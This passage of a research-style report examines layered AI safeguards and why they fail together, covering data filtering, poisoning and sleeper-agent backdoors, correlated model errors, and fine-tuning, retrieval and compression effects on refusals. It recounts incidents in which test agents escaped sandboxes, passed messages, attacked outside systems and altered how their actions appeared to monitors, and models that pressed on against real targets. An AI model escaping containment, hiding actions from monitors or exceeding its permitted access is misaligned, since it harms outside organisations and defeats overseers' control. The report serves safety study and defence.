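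But 10,000 steps isn't much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 an hour each. Someone who has paid $100 can probably pay $1,000. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the text may be harder to get than the computing power. The research collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. If they're right, the filter protects mainly against people who can't collect the missing documents, and not against a state weapons programme, which could.

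Filtering has another weakness that more training data wouldn't fix. It removes facts from the model's memory, but the model can still use those facts if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. An assistant that can search the web may find such passages by itself.

The lower layer therefore needs a higher one to control what the model reads. A developer that runs its own model can provide that control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could keep a library of dual-use biology and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The weights themselves would contain little of this material, so a vaccine researcher would get full help and other users would not. With an open-weight model, nobody can control access in this way. Circuit breaking did stop the models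 from using the supplied passages, so the two methods worked better together than either alone. Even so, none of the tested defences held when an attacker combined further training with supplied text.

It's not clear how much this weakness matters. Someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model's help. But experts search better than novices, and a model that knows the field might also search better than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

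Later research has been less encouraging than *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI used filters from its earlier model GPT-4o to remove text about hazardous biology from the gpt-oss training data, but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering ineffective. They conclude that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how the developer does it, and developers rarely publish enough detail to compare their methods. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab still called the approach a research question rather than an established solution. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, describes built-in safeguards in general as "early-stage and technically demanding".

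Developers of tamper-resistant training methods often claim that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning or more, but Casper and colleagues put the best result in tests by other researchers at several hundred. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes this gap to differences in the attacks, assumptions and measures that researchers choose. It provides a common set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models. A shared test should at least make it harder for developers to choose only attacks that their own method survives.

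Filtering has also done little against tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which probably don't come from any small set of documents. Among fields of knowledge, hacking may be the hardest to filter, because attackers and defenders use much of the same material. Removing that material to prevent attacks might also leave a model unable to help a hospital repair a hacked server.

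### Faults that stay hidden

A company that runs the model itself can add as many filters as it likes, but it still has to know what they should look for. Someone who plants text in the training data can teach the model a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so it passes the tests.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents however large the training collection is. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.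 The team saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. Developers once had some reason to hope that large collections would dilute the poison, because attacks would get harder as collections grew if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text.

The planted behaviour in the main experiments was harmless, since the trigger only made the model produce gibberish. A subtler behaviour might take more documents, and the largest commercial models are much bigger than 13 billion weights. But if the number of documents needed is nearly constant, an attacker can make filtering harder by planting more of them. Suppose that 250 documents are always enough and that fewer always fail. If the attacker plants 2,500, the filter has to catch more than 90% of them, and if he plants 25,000, it has to catch more than 99%. Developers filtering out biology know what subject to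 look for, but when they filter out poison they may not know what the trigger looks like or what it does.

Safety training may not remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, once a model has learned it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoor survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Training on those inputs sometimes made things worse by teaching the model to misbehave only when it saw the exact trigger, which made it look safer in tests.

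Hubinger and colleagues' experiment shows that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. They inserted the backdoor on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

Later results on detection are more hopeful for those who have the model's weights. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that linear probes could detect almost perfectly when these models were about to misbehave. They cautioned that a deliberately planted backdoor may be easier to detect than one that arises by itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. Like a bank that rents its model, the fourth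 team could only send the model requests, and it failed.

The bank's £500 limit on transfers would still contain the damage from a backdoor that nobody had found. But a limit helps only if the harm comes from an action that somebody thought to restrict. If the model inserts a flaw into code that a customer copies into his own product, the transfer limit doesn't apply, and the customer depends on whoever reviews the code.

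### Harm in small pieces

A risk can remain even when the model has no fault and no single answer is harmful. A person working on a weapon could ask twenty questions that any biology student might ask, then combine the answers himself. A filter that checks one conversation at a time may be right to allow every question.

Monitoring can do better by combining evidence across questions. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and each of the twenty questions is twice as common among attackers as among everyone else. After one question, the odds that the user is an attacker double to 2 in a million, which is still too low to act on. If the questions are independent pieces of evidence, all twenty together multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, so the user is about as likely to be an attacker as not.

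The questions aren't independent. A student on a virology course may ask all twenty in a week, so the real figure should be much lower. The calculation also assumes that somebody connects the questions. If the attacker spreads them evenly over four accounts, the five questions on each multiply the odds by only 2⁵, or 32, and no account stands out. If he uses four companies' models, no company has the whole record, and if he runs an open-weight model at home, nobody records his questions.

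This makes log-keeping and identity checks more important than they look. When Anthropic lets customers use Fable with no data retention, it gives up much of its ability to connect one question with another. According to CBS News, Anthropic's control of its own systems helped it discover in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them.

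A developer that wants to keep the benefit to the student has to look for the pattern at a higher layer. At the lower layers, training the model to refuse all twenty questions would make it useless to the student, and filtering the subject out of the training data would have much the same effect.

Bias is spread across decisions in a similar way, though usually unintentionally. A lender's model might approve 70% of applicants from one group and 66% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. If each refusal has a plausible reason, a filter that checks refusals one by one will not detect the difference.

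The lender can detect the gap only statistically, from many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 2,100 applicants from each group. By then, it would have turned down about 85 people in the second group whom it would have approved if they had been in the first. A small lender might never see enough applicants to notice. The lender also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and many companies avoid recording that.

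Once a lender has measured the gap, it can change the approval rule, stop using the model for borderline cases or review past refusals. A later layer can therefore correct the bias in future decisions, but only after the decisions that revealed it have harmed other applicants. Retraining the model may also help, but the lender would have to measure the gap again, because approval rates that are even in the developer's tests may not be even among the lender's own customers.

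### One defect in a thousand products

If a thousand lenders use the same biased model, the bias may affect all of them. Each may discover it separately, at its own expense, or not at all.

Extra safeguards around one product help because a harm has to get past all of them, but a defect in a model that many companies build on is fully repaired only if every company fixes its own product. Suppose 1,000 companies each build a product on a defective model, and each has a 90% chance of finding and fixing the defect. On average, 100 products would stay defective. Even if each company had a 99.9% chance, and they acted independently, there would be only a 37% chance that all 1,000 products got fixed (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

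A developer can replace a faulty model for every user only if it runs the model itself. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, outsiders found the model excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but the old copies would still work, and their owners would have to hear about the problem and choose to switch.

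A developer that finds a serious defect in an open model may be unable to list the products built on it and warn their makers. People fine-tune open models, compress them, merge them with others and publish the results, often in another country and under another name. A company that uses one of these later versions may not know which models it came from, and anyone who altered it along the way could have added a fault. Researchers can compare two models' weights to test whether one descends from the other, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods also work poorly on models that have several parents. Developers can build identifying marks into a model, but common alterations may erase them.

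In the table, "lowest layer" means the layer closest to the training data where a fix could remove the risk rather than just contain it.

| Risk | Lowest layer that can remove it | What higher layers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous scientific knowledge in open or stolen weights | Training data, if the developer leaves out the field | Nothing that the person holding the weights can't switch off. Controls outside the AI system, such as those on laboratory supplies, still work |
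| Hacking skill in open or stolen weights | Training data in principle, at the cost of much defensive skill | Before release or theft: filters, vetted access and security for the weights. Afterwards: faster repair of the software under attack |
| Poisoned training data | Training data, if someone can identify the poisoned documents | Limit what the model can do, and probe its internal activity |
| Hidden behaviour that survives safety training | Training data, by training again without its source | Limit actions, review outputs such as code, and audit the model with access to its weights |
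| Harm spread over many innocent requests | Training data, at the cost of the legitimate uses | Connect requests across time and accounts, and check identities |
| Bias spread over many decisions | Training data or the model, though often only in part | Measure outcomes by group, change the decision rule and review past refusals |
| A defect inherited by many products | The layer where it arose, usually the data or the model | Each company can contain it in its own product. A developer that runs the model can replace it for everyone |

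## Why do layers that look separate fail together?

A request that is hard for every filter can defeat several layers at once. So can an assumption shared by several training methods, a mistake that many models make, a person who relaxes because another safeguard exists, or the failure of a server that two safeguards depend on.

### Seven training techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether different techniques for training safe behaviour would fail under the same conditions. They picked seven techniques to represent four influential families of research. From their reading of the literature, they then picked seven conditions that could each defeat many techniques at once:

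- *cost*: the safer system is so much more expensive, or works so much worse, that developers won't use it
- *leaps*: AI ability becomes extreme or rises very suddenly
- *deception*: the model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its trainers' aims
- *collusion*: AI systems that should check one another cooperate instead
- *spillover*: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general
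- *hard judging*: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
- *bad generalisation*: good behaviour in training turns into something dangerous in new situations

For each of the 49 combinations, they argued from the way the technique works whether the condition would threaten it.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they rate highly | Leaps, deception, spillover, hard judging, bad generalisation |
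| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written rules | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor's judgements train a stronger model | The same five, plus collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Leaps, collusion, spillover, hard judging, bad generalisation (cost unclear) |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty | Deception, bad generalisation |
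| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, and a new model learns from the combined result | Cost, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost (leaps and collusion unclear) |

Every condition that threatens human feedback also threatens AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, so a developer that uses all three is no better protected against those conditions than one that uses only human feedback. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the fact that all three techniques belong to the standard training process and assume that judging work is easier than doing it. These features also make the techniques easy to adopt, so developers are most likely to combine the techniques that overlap most.

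Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only bad generalisation threatens both. Dung and Mai want more research on combining them, though they know of no highly capable general system trained by debate. By the same reasoning, their table suggests that representation engineering and Scientist AI are an even better pair, since they share no failure condition. But adding a cheap technique to an expensive one doesn't make the expensive one easier to afford.

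Dung and Mai treat iterated amplification inconsistently. Their table lists it as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both, and in the discussion they name only debate and Scientist AI as safe from deception. The proceedings version (Dung and Mai, 2026), published in July with a slightly different subtitle, has the same discrepancy. If the text is right, four conditions threaten iterated amplification instead of two, which contradicts their claim in the discussion that it is one of the two techniques with the fewest weaknesses.

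Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it contains no experiment. A mark in the table means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible, so two techniques with identical rows might still rarely fail together. They also left out monitoring, testing and outside controls, so the comparison mainly covers the lower layers and doesn't show whether the bank's payment limit and the model's training might fail together. They do expect such different measures to be useful additions.

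### Models that make the same mistakes

Many filters and monitors are language models, so a company might hope to make them independent by buying them from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

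On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, when two of the 71 models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, agreement also rose by about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A company that buys two highly accurate models from rival developers may therefore get less variety than their different developers would suggest.

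Some of this agreement has ordinary causes. A wrong answer may be tempting to anyone, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an earlier study, found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 models tested had missed. It also traced some of the models' agreement to flaws in the test.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

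Most safeguards don't work by voting, though, so the important number is how often all of them miss. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, which is better than the best model alone. All 15 missed the other 1.6%. If their errors had been independent, they would all have missed only about 6 questions in a million, even if every model except the best had missed half the questions.

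Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was particularly strong for models from the same company. A monitor that reviews an agent's work could likewise miss mistakes that it would have made itself.

They also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some applicants were a poor fit, so error doesn't explain all of the difference, but when one model underrates a good applicant, applying to more employers helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

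None of these studies tested safety filters. They mostly measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often two filters both miss a harmful request. The closest evidence on that comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who found that a probe complements a text classifier better than a second text classifier does. A different kind of detector may therefore add more variety than a detector from a different supplier.

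### Layers tested one at a time

A company can test each layer thoroughly and still know little about how the layers perform together. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of a pipeline of safeguards on a set of questions about catastrophic misuse. The pipeline stopped all conventional attempts to bypass it, but 71% of attempts designed for layered defences succeeded.

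McKenzie and colleagues built their experimental pipeline from freely available models, probably much smaller than those in commercial products, and without the extensive training data behind filters like Anthropic's. But the pipeline was also stricter than any ordinary product could be, because they let it block 15% of harmless requests. The 71% is therefore a poor estimate for any company's system, but it shows that a perfect score against conventional attempts can be weak evidence of safety. McKenzie and colleagues still call layering "a sound principle" and want developers to test the whole system against people who understand its structure.

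### Faults that a later layer hides

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents, argued in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that breaking one safeguard in a layered system usually has no visible effect, because the others still work. Staff under pressure to save money or time therefore get no warning when they let a safeguard lapse. Several departments may each do this, and whether one department's shortcut is safe depends on shortcuts elsewhere that it can't see.

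Suppose the detector that scans emails for the bank's assistant stops working after an update in April. The payment limit still rejects transfers to thieves, so no customer complains. In June, another team raises the limit for business customers, which seems reasonable to them because they believe the detector will catch most attacks.

A hidden fault matters more the longer it lasts. A filter that breaks on average once every 1,000 days will be out of action about 0.35% of the time if someone tests it every week and repairs it at once, but about 16% of the time if someone tests it only once a year. Sharing a test date can also make two safeguards more likely to fail together. If two such filters are tested on the same day each year, both will be out of action about 3.4% of the time, rather than the 2.6% you get by multiplying their individual rates, because both are most likely to be broken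 just before the test.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave operators little time to react. A safeguard is another part, so it can add interactions that nobody foresaw. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

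Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied similar reasoning to guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). People who know that someone else is checking may check less carefully. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90% of faults, but two reviewers catch only 60% each because they count on each other. Together they catch 84%, which is less than one reviewer working alone. For the second reviewer to help, each must catch more than about 68%.

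Sagan also warned that people who feel better protected may take greater risks. The space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first at each joint. On the night before the fatal launch in 1986, the rockets' manufacturer recommended going ahead, partly because it expected the second seal to hold if the first did not.

All three arguments have reasonable replies. Rasmussen's problem is worst when later layers stop errors without reporting them. If the bank's payment code reports every transfer it rejects to the team that runs the detector, a sudden rise in rejections will reveal the detector's failure. Against Perrow, researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organisations that ran complicated and dangerous operations for years with few serious accidents, and credited redundancy with some of that success. Simple safeguards also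 add few interactions, so a £400 payment limit, for example, is unlikely to cause a new kind of accident.

Evidence that safeguards lead people to take more risks is mixed. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers drove less carefully. Companies may respond differently, because drivers can be hurt in their own crashes, while a company that skips a check may pass the harm on to its customers.

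For AI developers, the evidence is a handful of incidents with no comparison group. The most detailed accounts describe tests in spring and summer 2026 in which AI agents reached real systems.

### One service behind two barriers

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a hacking test called ExploitGym to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it didn't plan to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer with no internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

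OpenAI provided an internal package service so that the agents could get the software packages they needed without fetching them from the internet. The barrier between the agents and the internet and the barrier between one agent and another both depended on this service, because it had its own internet connection and didn't keep its users' activity separate. Many research workloads also shared one credential for it. Agents could leave messages for one another on the service, and they used previously unknown flaws in it to get online.

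This is close to what Perrow described. OpenAI had introduced the service partly as a safeguard, and it became the agents' main way out.

Most of the other safeguards were missing. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review that protect its products. Its monitors that read models' written reasoning covered only other work that it considered riskier. A diagram of OpenAI's safeguards would have shown many layers between its models and Hugging Face, but during this test the sandbox had to substitute for most of them.

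There had been warnings. By late May, agents in earlier training runs had already used the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI then closed the flaws it had found, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to the internet through the same service.

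The leaders who handled the crash didn't realise what the messages meant, and rebuilding the service erased the messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. Rasmussen's account fits well, since the barriers had failed more than six weeks before the main attack, mostly without consequences visible from outside. Sagan's account fits less clearly. Staff may have assumed someone else was dealing with the problem, but they may also have misjudged it or failed to tell the right people.

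OpenAI later tested what the missing layers would have done. Adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results suggest the missing layers would have helped, but the second probably overstates how much, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

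The monitors may not be fully independent of the agents either. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents altered how some of their own actions appeared, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. If that is correct, the monitors would still have worked, but a monitor that depends on a record the agent can change would fail along with the agent.

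METR's report is independent of OpenAI in important ways. METR took no payment other than about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, and it examined more than a thousand transcripts with help from Redwood Research. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, so OpenAI is the only source on whether those repairs work.

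### A test environment that was not sealed

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out of it.

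The same misunderstanding weakened the safeguards inside the model. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so their safety training could help only if they realised that the systems they were attacking were real. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that one of its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though Anthropic warns against reading much into three separate cases.

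As at OpenAI, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions. Anthropic argues that this is safe only when the test is properly contained. The same false belief, that the test was contained, therefore left the network open, misled the models and justified running without the other layers.

Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked the connections beforehand or read the logs more carefully. This could be the shirking that Sagan described, with each company relying on the other, but it could equally be an ordinary miscommunication. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

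Irregular supplied the environment in all three of Anthropic's cases, so they are closer to one containment failure than to three. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment OpenAI ran itself, so the two companies' incidents don't share that cause. But Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. When a few specialist firms test most of the leading models, a mistake in one firm's standard set-up could affect several developers at once.

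### Separating the layers again

Both companies have since changed how they run these tests:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: many workloads depended on one package service | Removed the service from this research environment and is redesigning the network so that breaking into one service doesn't by itself open the internet |
| OpenAI: the reasoning monitors didn't cover these tests | Now requires monitoring for all training by trial and error, and all evaluations, that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
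| OpenAI: an alert didn't stop the run | Expects staff to pause the activity after a top-priority alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is false |
| Anthropic: an outside partner's environment had internet access | Stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and plans stricter checks with suppliers |
| Anthropic: nobody caught the problem while the tests ran | Plans to expand continuous monitoring of test transcripts |

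OpenAI's network change addresses the common cause most directly, because it separates two barriers that had depended on the same service. The extra monitoring adds a missing layer but takes considerable computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The new monitoring cascade starts with detectors that read the model's internal activity and ends with more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This may be the only way to keep up with thousands of fast agents, but it could mean that the safeguards again share origins with the models they guard. If a company uses closely related models as the agent, the monitor and the tester that looks for holes in the sandbox, all three may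 overlook the same thing. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this overlap could grow as models improve, so a company would have to measure it again with each new generation.

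## Does a safety result from one stage hold at the next?

The developer tested the bank's model before the bank added a payment tool, its own instructions, customers' invoices and a filter. The results are therefore for a different system from the one customers use.

A test result applies to the *configuration* tested, which is the combination of weights, instructions, tools, data, users and safeguards. A model's name identifies the weights at most. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but their different filters led to very different results on hacking tests. Sometimes the name doesn't identify even the weights, because people fine-tune or compress models without renaming them.

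Updating AI systems would be impractical if every change invalidated all earlier safety results. Researchers have therefore run the same safety tests before and after the most common changes to find out how much of a good result still holds.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Companies often fine-tune a model on examples of their own work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this weakens the model's refusals even when no one intends it to. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5. After training on one collection, Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from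 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the training data lowered the GPT-3.5 figure only to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a hospital that tested only medical knowledge would have seen almost no change. Repairing the model can also go wrong. In a separate run, an overly strong correction to the weights left the refusal rate at 13.5%, so a repaired model needs the same test as a damaged one.

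The effect of medical fine-tuning on safety varies from model to model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that it made one model, UltraMedical, safer and three others less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found that two medical models were less safe than the general models they came from, with the larger one losing more safety. The measurements are also unreliable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. A company therefore has to test the exact weights it plans to use, since results for a similar model or an earlier training run may not apply.

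### A narrow fault that spreads

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can damage its seemingly unrelated behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a computer-security class, so the flaws alone can't have caused it. The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

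This is the "spillover" in Dung and Mai's list. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the damage as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict where it would appear from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, which may one day help testers decide which questions to ask. Until then, testers using a short list of questions could easily miss the damage. For example, a software company that fine-tuned a model on its own flawed code would probably test the model's code but might never test its answers to other questions.

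### Adding documents

Many products use *retrieval*, searching a collection of documents and giving the model the best matches along with the user's question. This reduces factual mistakes, and one might expect it to make the model safer too if the documents are harmless.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from Bloomberg and two universities, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question twice, once on its own and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked. Eight of the eleven gave far more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

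Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, yet Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with those sets. It sometimes used harmless text for harmful purposes, and sometimes added its own knowledge, although its instructions were to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that the refusals learned in safety training don't carry over because summarising sources is too different from the situations in that training.

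A follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), confirms this only for some models. It tested five open-weight models on 346 harmful questions. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so search quality couldn't affect the results. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the answer. When the documents covered the topic but lacked the answer, three models stayed at about their original rate of unsafe answers or below it, Phi-4 rose slightly and Qwen-2.5 rose more clearly. Unrelated documents made every model safer, partly because the models replied that they couldn't find the information.

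Qwen-2.5 was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe when given documents that contained the answer. Its chat results would therefore have been a poor reason to choose it for use with documents. Both studies tested models without the filters that a product might add. The follow-up left out commercial models because asking them its questions would have broken their terms of service.

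### Compressing the weights

A model that runs on a laptop or phone is usually a compressed copy, with each weight rounded to one of a few values. A 4-bit copy allows sixteen values per weight and takes up about a quarter of the original's space. People usually check that the copy is still capable but assume that it still refuses harmful requests.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit compressed copies on the same requests. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe when compressed. In a test that made refusing harder, an AI judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's replies and 24.2% of the copy's. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. The original complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts and the copy with 34.8%, but the copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. The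 third model showed no significant change.

The amount of rounding doesn't explain these results. Kaya added random errors of the same size to the weights, and on average they hardly changed refusals. A different 4-bit format didn't change the behaviour of either affected model. A safety result therefore applies to one particular compressed copy, and "4-bit" is too vague to identify it. Kaya tested only three models, all with 3 or 4 billion weights, so much larger models may respond differently.

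Heavier compression has other effects that ordinary quality measures miss. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that, at 3 bits, models gave biased answers to between 6% and 21% of the test items they had previously answered without bias. A company that hosts a model can also compress the model's working memory during a conversation, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested eleven models this way and found that refusals began to collapse at 6 bits in a Qwen model but only at 2 bits in a Gemma model, so no single setting was safe for all of them. A customer who rents the model might not know about the change.

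### From talking to acting

Most refusal training teaches a model what to write. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the refusals also apply to actions. They wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a plain chat version and in versions for a model with tools. They used fixed rules in code to decide whether a model's use of a tool was unsafe, for instance a request for protected patient data. For each of five open-weight models, they counted how often a request the model had refused in chat led to an unsafe action when the model had tools.

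| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe action with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed more than twice as often once it had tools. Command R's score, which appears safest, may reflect a general tendency not to use tools, since it used one on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those uses was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the instructions helped every model, lowering Gemma's rate from 25% to 3% but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

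The wording of the requests changed along with the tools, so Gupta and colleagues can't say how much of the gap comes from the tools. They also recorded the models' attempted actions without executing them. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found a gap between words and actions in every frontier model it tested, so the problem isn't limited to these five models.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two models in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer, using the same wording with and without tools. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never wrote anything that broke the rule, but with a transfer tool it broke the limit or tried to in 63% of plain cases and in 85% of cases where the request called the transfer something like an internal correction. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model without tools can't make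 a transfer at all. But it shows that a bank should count attempted transfers as well as completed ones, because its payment code can hide the model's faults by blocking the transfers.

### Safe parts, harmful together

A system can do harm even when each of its parts passes its own test. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that someone who divided a harmful task between a capable, well-behaved model and a weaker, less careful one succeeded much more often than with either alone. The capable model never had to produce anything malicious, so testing it more thoroughly wouldn't have helped.

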